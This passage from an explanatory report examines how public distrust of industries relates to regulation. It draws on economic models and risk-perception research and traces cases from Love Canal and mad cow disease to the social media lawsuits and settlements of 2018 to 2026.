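| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.00 | Open entry | None |
| 80% | 0.20 | −0.02 | Open entry | None |
| 60% | −0.10 | −0.06 | Permission | 0.15 |
| 30% | −0.55 | −0.18 | Permission | 0.26 |
| 0% | −1.00 | −0.38 | Permission | 0.38 |

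The vote changes when about 63 percent of people are civic. Above that point nobody needs to pay a bribe, so dishonesty brings no advantage, and the model includes a tiny bonus for civic owners that makes being civic the better choice. Below it, uncivic people can buy their way into business and collect bribes when they serve as officials. A society that starts above 63 percent therefore becomes more civic until it has no regulation, while one that starts below becomes less civic until everyone is uncivic and regulation is heavy. Both outcomes are stable because anyone who behaves differently from the rest earns less.

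The bottom row shows why people might want more government even when they know it is corrupt. The bribe keeps half of the harmful businesses out, so corrupt control does less damage than no control. A complete ban on business would be better still, with a result of 0, so people in that society want even more control than they have.

This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that officials can only refuse everybody or take bribes. They cannot examine products and block only the dangerous ones, as the FDA does with medicines, so the model leaves out regulators that earn the public's trust by doing their job well.

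### Which causes which?

Comparing countries does not show what happens when trust falls within one of them. The share of Americans who trusted the federal government to do what is right fell from about three-quarters in 1964 to about a quarter in 1980. Congress passed major laws on pollution, workplace safety and consumer products in the first half of that period, but by the end it was deregulating airlines and trucking.

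Trust in other people is also a poor guide to trust in one industry. Swedes are among the most trusting people in the survey, yet Sweden allows only a state monopoly to sell wine and spirits in shops. The number of steps needed to register a company measures paperwork, so a country could require a dozen forms from a new bakery and still have no safety law on chemicals or AI.

Regulation may also cause distrust, as the model implies. Economists often deal with this problem by finding something that affects only one of the two, but Aghion and colleagues could not find such a factor. Legal traditions, for example, shape regulation, but the colonists who brought them to new countries also brought their beliefs about trust. Aghion and colleagues describe their evidence as consistent with distrust causing regulation, but not as proof.

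"Regulation and Distrust" compares countries at one time, but it also studies the end of communism, which it treats as a sudden reduction in government control. One criticism, in the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulation and Economic Opportunity* (2021), overlooks this second study and says the paper relies purely on the correlation across countries. The paper's model predicts that loosening control in a society with little trust will make trust fall further. Between 1990 and 2000, distrust of civil servants did rise about 12 points more in former communist countries than in rich democracies, but the extra rise in distrust of companies and of other people was too small to rule out chance. These countries also went through severe recessions and changed nearly every institution they had, so looser regulation was only one possible cause.

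Pinotti (2012), in *Trust, Regulation and Market Failures*, argues that worry about how businesses will behave leads people to demand government intervention, more than the reverse. After he accounts for differences in trust, heavy regulation is no longer associated with worse economic results. This is consistent with regulation being more a response to bad behaviour than a cause of it, but the evidence still comes largely from comparing countries.

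Distrust of companies seems to increase demand for government more reliably than distrust of officials does, but even this effect is small. Aghion and colleagues asked respondents, on a scale from 1 to 10, whether the government should take more responsibility for providing for people. Those with no confidence in major companies scored about 0.2 higher than otherwise similar people in the same country. Those with no confidence in civil servants scored only 0.03 higher, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

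New rules can also damage trust in the government that makes them. Daniele, Martinangeli and colleagues argue that people very worried about a problem blame the government for weak rules, while less worried people resent having to follow rules they think unnecessary. In a survey experiment by Daniele and others in four European countries during the Covid-19 pandemic, prompting people to think hard about the virus lowered trust in institutions mostly among less worried people. Worried people instead lost more trust in their fellow citizens.

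These studies are fairly good evidence that distrust of business and a wish for more state control go together, both within and between countries. The evidence that distrust causes that wish is much weaker. None of the studies followed one industry over time to see whether falling trust led to a stricter law.

### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. His evidence came from a survey, archived as *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*. He had roughly a hundred students imagine a nuclear power plant in their community and gave them 45 invented news items about it. For each item on its own, they said whether it would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, and by how much.

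Bad news affected trust far more than good news did. A cover-up of a safety problem did great damage, while a year without problems helped little. The only good news that raised trust much was the creation of a board of local residents and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down. The students apparently gave managers little credit for promises or a clean record, and much more for accepting outsiders who could overrule them.

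Later surveys found limits to the asymmetry. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found it again in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, but many Britons already disliked such food and may have been readier to believe bad news about it. Existing opinions also mattered in two surveys on nuclear power and food by Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002). People who already distrusted an industry ended up with less trust than its supporters after both good and bad news.

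The kind of news may matter too. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, expected the asymmetry to be weaker for general policies than for concrete events. A related working paper by Eiser and White reports that news about policies changes trust more than news about single events. If that is right, a company could lose more trust by weakening its safety policy than by having one accident. But most of this research uses questionnaires to measure how people react to news, and people may forget real news within a week.

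The asymmetry can be rational. Suppose people think a plant has a 10 percent chance of being badly run. A badly run plant has a near miss in one year out of five, and a well-run plant in one year out of fifty. After a single near miss, the chance that the plant is badly run rises to 53 percent. A year without a near miss is only weak evidence of good management, because even a badly run plant has none in four years out of five. It takes twelve such years in a row to bring the figure back down to 10 percent.

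The same arithmetic explains why a small accident can matter so much. If a badly run plant is a hundred times more likely to have a disaster than a well-run one, one harmless near miss makes a disaster look about five times more likely. Researchers call this an accident's signal value. People react most strongly when an accident looks like the result of incompetent management and a sign of worse to come. Three Mile Island caused few if any deaths, but it showed that trained operators could misunderstand their own reactor for hours. The public may learn nothing new from a crash that kills dozens of people in a familiar way, such as a bus leaving an icy road.

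### How a fear can outgrow the danger

People usually learn about such risks from one another, which can make a danger seem greater than it is. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) starts from the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Each time somebody mentions a danger, others recall it more easily, so they think it more likely and mention it more themselves.

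Two social processes speed this up. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject adopt the beliefs that others seem to hold. In a reputational cascade, people repeat a view, or keep quiet about their doubts, to win approval. Together, these can increase public agreement even when hardly anybody has new evidence. Campaigners can start the process deliberately by choosing which cases to publicise.

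Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old canal where a chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste. In 1978, after frightening reports in the local paper, a resident named Lois Gibbs began organising her neighbours. That August the state declared a health emergency and advised pregnant women and children under two to leave. The other residents asked why they were any safer. In May 1980 the press reported that a government study had found damaged chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents. Scientists had not yet reviewed the study, and they later discredited it. Two days after residents held two federal officials hostage, President Carter agreed to move another 700 families.

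By then, people who questioned the evidence risked being accused of joining a cover-up. A panel of scientists appointed by New York's governor endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but this had little effect on the debate. In December 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which set aside $1.6 billion to clean up waste sites and made companies pay for old dumps (step 3 on the strictness scale). Officials had begun drafting a law before the publicity started, but Kuran and Sunstein think the publicity was crucial to getting it passed.

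Kuran and Sunstein emphasise that later studies found no abnormal pattern of illness at Love Canal. But a study of a few hundred families can easily miss a modest increase in a rare disease. The residents were also right about part of the problem, since early tests found low levels of cancer-causing chemicals in basements. Kuran and Sunstein accept that campaigns like the residents' often do good by drawing attention to problems officials have neglected for years.

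Some experimental evidence supports the idea that fears grow as people pass them on. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave volunteers balanced information and had them pass it along chains, with each person writing a message for the next. Messages about a dreaded subject became more negative along the way.

Other researchers object to treating public fear as a mistake. In *Fear of Democracy*, a reply to Sunstein's later work, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argue that people's views of risk express their values, including what kind of society they want. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) add that experts' judgements reflect their values too, and that a democracy cannot simply dismiss what the public thinks. Sunstein (2006) answers in *Misfearing* that people neglect serious dangers as well as fear trivial ones, and that letting values decide questions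 of fact is itself a thinking error.

Public fear can also reflect information that experts lack. Residents may notice a smell before anyone has tested the air. People who know nothing about chemistry or biology can still judge whether an official has a motive to reassure them, and sometimes they are right to be suspicious.

### From mad cows to modified crops

For years British ministers insisted that people could not catch mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle, by eating beef. In 1990 the agriculture minister offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. On 20 March 1996, the government announced that the disease had probably spread to people. The public had been right to doubt the reassurances, but some later forecasts of deaths were far too high. Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* mentions a possible 500,000 further deaths over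 thirty years, though fewer than 200 people in Britain have died of the human form so far.

Two weeks after the announcement, the European Commission approved imports of an American soybean genetically modified to survive weedkiller. The soybean had nothing to do with cattle disease, but the same kinds of officials and scientists were now promising that another food was safe. The policy scholar Julia Moore, whose argument the Wilson Quarterly summarises, traces much of Europe's resistance to modified food to "events that have no direct link to genetic engineering", above all the reversal over cattle disease. In 1999 a report on European Sources Online noted that many observers thought the same.

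Murphy and Levidow write that protests spread in the late 1990s and large supermarkets removed genetically modified ingredients from their own brands. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the European Union had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* records that a World Trade Organization panel later found that a general moratorium had been in effect from then until August 2003. The panel called it "de facto" because nobody had formally adopted it, according to InforMEA's case summary.

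The moratorium does not count as a tightening, even though its effects were severe. Modified crops had needed official approval in the European Union since the early 1990s, which put them at step 5. Governments moved new ones to step 6 in practice without passing a law. In February 2001 the European Parliament backed tougher approval rules. Issues in Science and Technology's *More than a Food Fight* saw this as a step towards ending the moratorium, but the moratorium lasted more than two years longer. The rules on labelling and tracing that the five governments had demanded followed in 2003, and the crops stayed at step 5.

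Mad cow disease probably made Europeans more willing to reject modified food, but it was not the only cause. In late May 1999, weeks before the five governments acted, the public learned that animal feed contaminated with dioxin, a toxic chemical, had entered the Belgian food supply. IFT's *Implications of the Belgian Dioxin Crisis* describes a society already used to distrusting regulators and scientists. The British government was not one of the five, although mad cow disease had done by far the most harm in Britain. The United States kept approving modified crops and did not find its first case of mad cow disease until December 2003, which fits Moore's argument. But American farmers and companies were also making money from the crops, while most European farmers did not grow them.

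### A model of trust and controversy

One scandal made the next controversy more likely, at least in Moore's account. Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, try to capture this kind of feedback mathematically, for AI that governments use in public decisions such as allocating welfare. In their model people are influenced by those they listen to. For a single person, the equations reduce to these:

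- Next trust = *a* × current trust + (1 − *a*) × original trust − *b* × current controversy
- Next memory = *γ* × current memory + *β* × current controversy + *α* × current trust
- Controversy = a fixed background level + memory

Controversy lowers trust by an amount that depends on *b*, but people's trust then drifts back towards its original level. *γ* sets how quickly old controversies fade, and *β* sets how strongly each controversy triggers the next.

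Whether the system recovers from a shock depends mostly on *γ* + *β*. In the main simulation these are 0.5 and 0.4, so about 90 percent of a disturbance carries over into the next period, and it takes about seven periods to shrink by half. If the sum were 0.99, it would take about 69. If the sum exceeds roughly 1, every disturbance grows without limit. This condition does not depend on the level of trust, so a society can be stable or fragile whether its trust is high or low.

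The remaining coefficient, *α*, has an unexpected sign, because Lai and colleagues assume that higher trust leads to more controversy. Their reasoning is that failures attract more attention when people expect a system to work well. A scandal that lowers trust therefore makes the next controversy slightly weaker, which helps stabilize the model. Runaway growth in their simulations comes instead from controversies leading to more controversies. If distrust increased controversy, as Moore's account of modified food suggests, the same equations would be less stable.

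Lai and colleagues call their assumption about *α* a modelling choice, and they have not fitted any of the numbers to surveys or news coverage. Their simulations use five or ten artificial people whose connections never change. The equations are linear, so the effect of a shock is proportional to its size, and no single scandal can make a stable system unstable. The model has no companies, elections or laws, so it cannot show whether a loss of trust would lead to regulation.

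## Lost trust without a national law: social media

American social media companies lost much of the public's trust after 2018 without a disaster like the Armagh collision or the elixir deaths. Over the next eight years, Congress repeatedly questioned their executives but passed no general law on how the companies handle people's data or design their products. State legislatures, foreign parliaments and eventually juries went further.

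### The immunity

In the early 1990s American courts gave online services a reason not to supervise what people posted. CompuServe did not review what appeared on its forums, and in 1991 a federal court treated it like a bookshop, which is not normally liable for defamation it doesn't know about. Its rival Prodigy removed offensive posts because it wanted to attract families. In 1995, after an anonymous user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, a New York court ruled that supervising posts made Prodigy a publisher, as responsible for the accusation as a newspaper is for a letter it prints.

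Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote Section 230 to reverse the Prodigy ruling. The first part stops courts from treating a service as the publisher of something another person wrote. The second part protects a service from liability when it removes material in good faith. Cox and Wyden also wanted a young industry to grow, and the text declares a policy of keeping the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act, which mainly aimed to keep indecent material away from children. The Supreme Court struck down the act's main restrictions on indecency the next year but left Section 230 in place.

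Courts soon read the immunity broadly. In 1995 a hoaxer on America Online advertised T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who received death threats. Zeran told the company, but more of the posts appeared. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that America Online was not liable, even though Zeran had warned it. He could still sue the hoaxer, but the hoaxer was never identified. Unlike the nuclear liability cap, which came with a fund for victims, Section 230 gave victims nothing in exchange for the claims it removed.

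The immunity has never covered federal crimes or copyright, and it does not protect what a company itself writes or makes. A separate 1998 law requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13. For most other harm to users, social media started at step 0.

### Two scandals

On 17 March 2018, newspapers in New York and London reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained Facebook users' data without their knowledge. About 270,000 people had installed a personality quiz, and Facebook had let the quiz's developer collect data on their friends as well. The quiz harvested roughly 87 million profiles, according to *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* (Schuettler, 2026).

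In 2017 the Ponemon Institute, a privacy research firm, found that 79 percent of Facebook users thought the company was committed to protecting their personal information. A week after the story broke, the figure was 27 percent. Trust fell more slowly on a broader question from the Pew Research Center, with the share of Americans who said technology companies had a positive effect on the country dropping from 71 percent in 2015 to 50 percent in 2019. Together these results come close to meeting the definition of a collapse in trust, although the Pew question covers the whole technology sector and some of that fall probably came before the scandal. People kept using Facebook, whose monthly users rose from 2.1 billion to 2.3 billion during 2018.

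The second scandal concerned teenagers. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal Facebook research that a former product manager, Frances Haugen, had copied. According to one slide, 32 percent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies. It added that on 11 of the 12 problems in the study, all except body image, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

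Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does to teenagers. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. That average can hide serious harm to a small group. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin had better evidence on cause because Facebook opened to American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006. They found that students' mental health worsened slightly after it arrived, by about 0.085 of a standard deviation. But this is weak evidence about 13-year-olds on TikTok, because it comes from college students using a version of Facebook with no recommendation algorithm. In December 2023 a committee of the National Academies concluded that the research did not show an effect on adolescents' health across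 the population.

Teenagers themselves became more worried. Pew found that 48 percent of them thought social media was mostly bad for people their age, up from 32 percent two years earlier, although only 14 percent said it was bad for them personally.

None of this fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event very well. The disclosures were sudden, but the harm was gradual, common and spread across the country, and each family usually learned of it alone.

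### What Congress passed and what it left

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified for two days in April 2018. Haugen testified in October 2021. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, Zuckerberg stood up and apologised to families who blamed social media for harm to their children.

The bills moved more slowly than the hearings. In July 2022 a House committee approved a general privacy bill 53 to 2, but it never reached the floor. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) that year. It would impose a duty of care, requiring platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent particular harms to minors, such as eating disorders and depression. That duty would put the law at step 3. The Senate passed KOSA 91 to 3 in 2024, but it then stalled in the House, where Republicans rewrote it at least three times and dropped the duty of care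 (The Washington Times, 2026).

On 29 June 2026 the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. It would require new parental controls and "reasonable policies" against certain dangers, including sexual exploitation and drug sales (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). KOSA's sponsors called it "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" (*Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*, 2026). In August a Senate committee approved KOSA with the duty of care, but the two chambers would still have to settle their differences (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026).

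Congress did pass several narrower laws. In April 2018, President Trump signed one that removed the immunity of sites that knowingly assist sex trafficking. But it was a response to the classified-advertising site Backpage, and the House had passed it before the Cambridge Analytica story broke. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner, on national security grounds, to sell the app's American business or lose the American market. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including AI-generated fakes, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. These laws had an advantage over the general bills because Republicans and Democrats could agree on what the harm was.

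### Why the general bills stalled

A rule about what teenagers see on a screen might restrict speech, unlike an inspector's order for a better brake. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, and in 2024 it indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to display. Opponents of the KIDS Act made similar arguments. Roll Call quotes Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, as saying that the government could pursue people who misuse a service but could not redesign the places where people speak. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that platforms would have to identify adults to work out which users were children.

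The parties also disagreed about what was wrong with social media. Many Republicans complained that the companies removed too much, especially from conservatives, while many Democrats complained that they left up too much false and hateful material. Section 230 protects companies whether they remove material or leave it up, so members of both parties attacked it but wanted opposite amendments. Children's safety was easier to agree on, as the Senate vote on KOSA showed, but some House Republicans feared that officials would use its duty of care to censor lawful opinions.

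Meta, Facebook's parent company, spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, but 91 senators still voted for KOSA. The lobbying may have mattered more in the House, where party leaders could keep the bill off the floor without a recorded vote. The industry was divided, as Microsoft, Snap and X endorsed the bill.

People who wanted a national law disagreed over whether it should override state laws. Californian Democrats objected to the 2022 privacy bill because it would have overridden much of their state's stronger law. The KIDS Act left committee in March 2026 on a party-line vote and gained Democratic support after its sponsors agreed to let stricter state laws stand. Meanwhile, the White House was discussing a deal with Blackburn in which it would back KOSA in return for overriding some state AI laws, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026).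 Children's advocates disliked the idea. The House left out any such provision, The Record reported.

Social media companies had preferred no federal law, but by then the lawsuits may have given them a reason to prefer a weak one. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor quoted by Roll Call, argued that companies could use the House bill to protect themselves in court.

### Regulators, states and foreign parliaments

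As Congress stalled, critics tried other venues, as opponents of nuclear power had done. Facebook had promised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in a 2012 settlement not to mislead people about privacy. In July 2019 the commission voted 3 to 2 for a new settlement over violations of that promise. Facebook paid $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue, and accepted outside assessments of its privacy programme. The settlement placed no new duties on other companies, and the two dissenters objected that Facebook could go on collecting much the same data.

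California moved much faster. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had been collecting signatures for a ballot measure on privacy since before the scandal. Facebook stopped funding the campaign against the measure in April 2018. Legislators then passed their own privacy law so that Mactaggart would withdraw his measure, which would have been hard for them to amend later. The governor signed the law on 28 June, 103 days after the Cambridge Analytica story. It let people see their data, delete it and stop its sale, and it covered large businesses of every kind. Kingdon's account fits this case well, because the proposal was ready and legislators had a deadline.

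Texas already had a 2009 law requiring companies to get consent before collecting biometric data, such as measurements of a face, but it did not sue Facebook's owner, Meta, under that law until 2022. Meta settled two years later for $1.4 billion, the largest sum a single state had won, according to *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta must cough up a record $1.4 billion* (Lathan, 2024).

State laws to protect children online faced First Amendment challenges almost immediately. In September 2022 California passed a code that would have made companies assess how their products might harm minors, but a federal judge blocked it a year later, before it took effect. In March 2023 Utah passed the first law requiring parents' consent for minors' accounts. The state later replaced that law, and a judge blocked the replacement. Judges also struck down laws in Arkansas and Ohio. NetChoice, a trade association whose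 members include Meta and Google, brought most of these cases.

The courts became more receptive to state laws on minors' use of social media in 2025. In September an appeals court let California enforce most of a law limiting personalised feeds for minors. In November another appeals court let Florida enforce its law while the case continued. The Florida law bars children under 14 from platforms with certain addictive features and requires parental consent at 14 and 15.

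Foreign parliaments faced fewer constitutional obstacles, and most of the companies were based in other countries. The European Union adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must assess the risks they create, including risks to minors, and pay for an independent audit every year (step 4). Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The EU issued the first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025.

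In Britain, the father of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had killed herself, spoke publicly about the self-harm posts she had seen. A few months later, in April 2019, the government proposed a duty of care for platforms. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and platforms had to comply with its main duties towards children from July 2025. The regulator can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue.

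Australia's Parliament acted much faster after a massacre than it did on children's use of social media. On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Twenty days later Parliament made it a crime for platforms to leave such footage up. It did not set a minimum age of 16 for accounts on major platforms until November 2024. Companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million under that law, but children and parents cannot be fined. The limit took effect on 10 December 2025. By mid-January platforms had removed about 4.7 million accounts, though that figure does not show how many children opened new ones.

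### Suing over the product

A parent who sues over a video that encouraged self-harm asks a court to treat the platform as the video's publisher, which Section 230 forbids. Lawyers got around this by using the law on defective products. They argued that a platform should be liable for a harmful feature whatever people post, just as a carmaker is liable for a badly placed fuel tank whoever is driving.

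Their first important success came in a case about Snapchat. In 2017 three young men in Wisconsin died when their car hit a tree at more than 100 miles per hour, shortly after one of them had opened a filter that displayed their speed on a photograph. Two families argued that Snap's filter encouraged reckless driving. In May 2021 a federal appeals court let them sue, because their claim concerned Snap's own filter and did not depend on anything users had posted.

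Thousands of families and school districts then sued Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Snap over addictive design. In November 2023, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in charge of many of these cases, ruled on each alleged defect separately. She allowed claims about weak age checks, poor parental controls and accounts that were hard to delete. But she held that Section 230 still gave the companies immunity for their recommendation algorithms, and for failing to limit session lengths or block use late at night, since such limits would restrict what they published.

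State attorneys general could also use consumer protection law, which punishes companies that deceive their customers. The immunity does not cover a company's own statements about its product's safety. The Haugen documents let the states compare Meta's statements with what its researchers had told their managers.

### The verdicts and settlements of 2026

The first two juries to decide such cases reached their verdicts on consecutive days in March 2026. A Santa Fe jury found that Meta had willfully violated New Mexico's consumer protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million, according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026). The state had asked for $2.2 billion, and Meta's shares rose in the hours after the verdict, DW reported.

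The next day a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who had used their platforms since childhood. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay rather than on posts. The jury set damages at $3 million and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July.

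In August the New Mexico judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ruled on the second part of the state's case. He compared the harm to children with pollution from a factory and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, display warnings and limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month. Huamani and Schuettler's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reported that the order applies only in New Mexico and has no deadline, and that Meta said it would appeal. Biedscheid declined to order changes to Meta's algorithms, partly because of Section 230, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). The two payments total $942 million, or roughly six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) put at about $60 billion.

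The largest case went to trial in Oakland on 18 August, before Gonzalez Rogers. It grew out of an investigation that several states opened after the *Wall Street Journal* articles, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). Eight days into the trial, Meta settled with 47 states and several territories without admitting wrongdoing, and the judge approved the deal the same day, Law360 reported. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, according to MLex (2026), which averages about 2 percent of its 2025 profit per year.

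The settlement also changes the product. California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18:

- A default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift.
- No notifications overnight or during school hours by default.
- No counts of likes, no cosmetic surgery filters, and the option of a feed that an algorithm has not personalised.

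Meta must also improve its age checks and give an independent auditor access to its staff and data. But the auditor's recommendations do not bind Meta, the states apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, and the deal does not restrict infinite scroll, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). The states did get Meta to agree to time limits and a night block, which a court could not easily have ordered, since Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in 2023 that families could not demand them as repairs to a defective product.

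Meta will owe a further $5 billion if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and payments. Its daily limit will then also fall to one hour, and its night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. This condition gives Meta less reason to fear losing teenagers to competitors with looser rules, and it gives the states a way to turn one company's settlement into something closer to an industry-wide rule. TikTok settled separately with Alabama in September for at least $100 million.

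A New Mexico jury also decided a case about Cambridge Analytica that month. Schuettler reports that the jury found more than 43 million violations in what Facebook had told people about protecting their data. The state asked for the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, which would come to about $215 billion, and the jury left the amount to the judge.

Most of the private cases have not been tried. The Los Angeles verdict came from a bellwether trial, a test case meant to show both sides what thousands of similar claims are worth. More than 3,000 cases are pending in each of two groups (Bansal, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*). All four companies settled before the next planned trials, except in one case where the plaintiff dropped the claim. Settlements set no precedent, and Eric Goldman, a law professor, told Bansal that they defeat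 the purpose of a test case.

Another law professor, Gregory Dickinson, thinks the companies are settling cases they might win. In his view, it is hard to prove that a particular feature harmed a particular child, but relying on that argument is risky when jurors dislike the defendant. If he is right, distrust can cost an industry money even when no legislature acts. However, the evidence for this is mostly lawyers' opinion, and Meta also had internal documents to worry about.

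### How long each venue took

The delays below run from the month of each scandal to the first binding change that followed it. Australia's age limit is also included because it went further than the country's earlier law.

| Venue | Binding change | Delay | Step of the new rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **After Cambridge Analytica, March 2018** | | | |
| California legislature | Privacy law, June 2018 | 3 months | 3 |
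| Australian Parliament | Law on violent footage, April 2019 | 13 months | 3 |
| FTC | Facebook settlement, July 2019 | 16 months | None, one company only |
| European Union | Digital Services Act, October 2022 | 4 years 7 months | 4 |
| British Parliament | Online Safety Act, October 2023 | 5 years 7 months | 3 |
| US Congress | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | 7 years 2 months | 3, intimate images only |
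| **After the Haugen documents, September 2021** | | | |
| California legislature | Children's design code, September 2022 | 12 months | 3, blocked in court |
| Australian Parliament | Minimum age of 16, November 2024 | 3 years 2 months | 3, or 6 for under-16s |
| Federal court | Meta settlement, August 2026 | 4 years 11 months | None, one company only |

The Cambridge Analytica scandal did not necessarily cause the laws that followed it. The Christchurch attack explains the first Australian law far better, and the European Union was already planning to update its rules on online services, which dated from 2000. The table omits Europe's general data protection law because the Union adopted it in 2016, two years before the scandal.

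The two fastest legal changes after Cambridge Analytica had causes besides distrust: a finished ballot measure in California and a massacre in Christchurch. The European Union and Britain had neither, and their laws took more than four years. Congress passed no general law. California passed its design code within a year of the Haugen documents, but a judge blocked it before it took effect. The table omits the American verdicts because a jury applying ordinary negligence law leaves the industry at step 0. The verdicts still matter to the companies because step 0 covers both complete immunity and full exposure to lawsuits. Social media has been moving from immunity towards exposure, even though the text of Section 230 has not changed since 2018.

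## How often harm leads to new law, and how long it lasts

Congress passed no general law on social media in the eight years after Cambridge Analytica, but it rewrote drug law about eight months after the public learned of the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths. Either case could be the exception. Finding out which requires a conversion rate, the share of widely publicized harms that are followed by stricter rules within a stated time. That rate can't be calculated from most histories of regulation.

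### Counting from the laws

Histories of American drug regulation have chapters on 1906, 1938 and 1962, when Congress passed laws. They mention the ginger extract that paralysed tens of thousands of people in 1930 only briefly, if at all, because no law followed it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper that proposes outside audits of AI companies, argues that many industries brought in rigorous outside oversight only after serious incidents. Its examples include the elixir, thalidomide and the 1956 collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon. Stricter rules followed all three, so these examples can't show how often serious incidents lead to new rules. The same passage also mentions a law with a different origin, the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which aviation leaders championed because they thought the airplane needed federal safety standards to succeed commercially.

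The invented figures below show how much the choice of accidents matters. Each row includes the accidents in the rows above it.

| Accidents counted | Number | Followed by a stricter law within three years | Conversion rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named in histories of regulation | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Led to a hearing in the legislature | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| Reached a national front page | 150 | 24 | 16% |
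| All fatal accidents | 600 | 36 | 6% |

Every row covers the same history and the same laws, and the rate falls from 90 percent to 6 percent only because the lower figures also count the forgotten accidents. The second row is also less neutral than it looks, since legislators tend to hold hearings when they are already inclined to act.

Even a complete count has to be compared with how often the law would tighten anyway. If the law on an industry tightens once every fifty years regardless of accidents, a randomly chosen date has a 3 in 50 chance, or 6 percent, of falling in the three years before a new law. On these figures, the average fatal accident does not change that chance, while one that reaches the front page nearly triples it.

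### What the studies have found

*Policy Shock* is a book of case studies on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. In the concluding chapter, Balleisen and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly chose cases in which some change followed, because they wanted to know how rules change after a crisis, not whether they do. They suggest that American mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may be crises that changed little, and they cite the acid rain programme of 1990 as a major reform that no crisis preceded. However, Congress reorganised the federal emergency agency the year after Katrina, so careful researchers could disagree about whether that crisis changed little.

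The legal responses to the book's leading examples also vary. Its *Introduction* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) starts with the financial panic of 2008, the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010 and the Fukushima meltdowns of 2011. Congress responded to the panic by passing the Dodd–Frank Act, a sweeping financial law. The Deepwater Horizon blowout killed eleven workers and spilled nearly five million barrels of oil, but Congress passed no major law on drilling safety. The Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for about five months and broke up the agency that had both collected oil revenue and policed the rigs.

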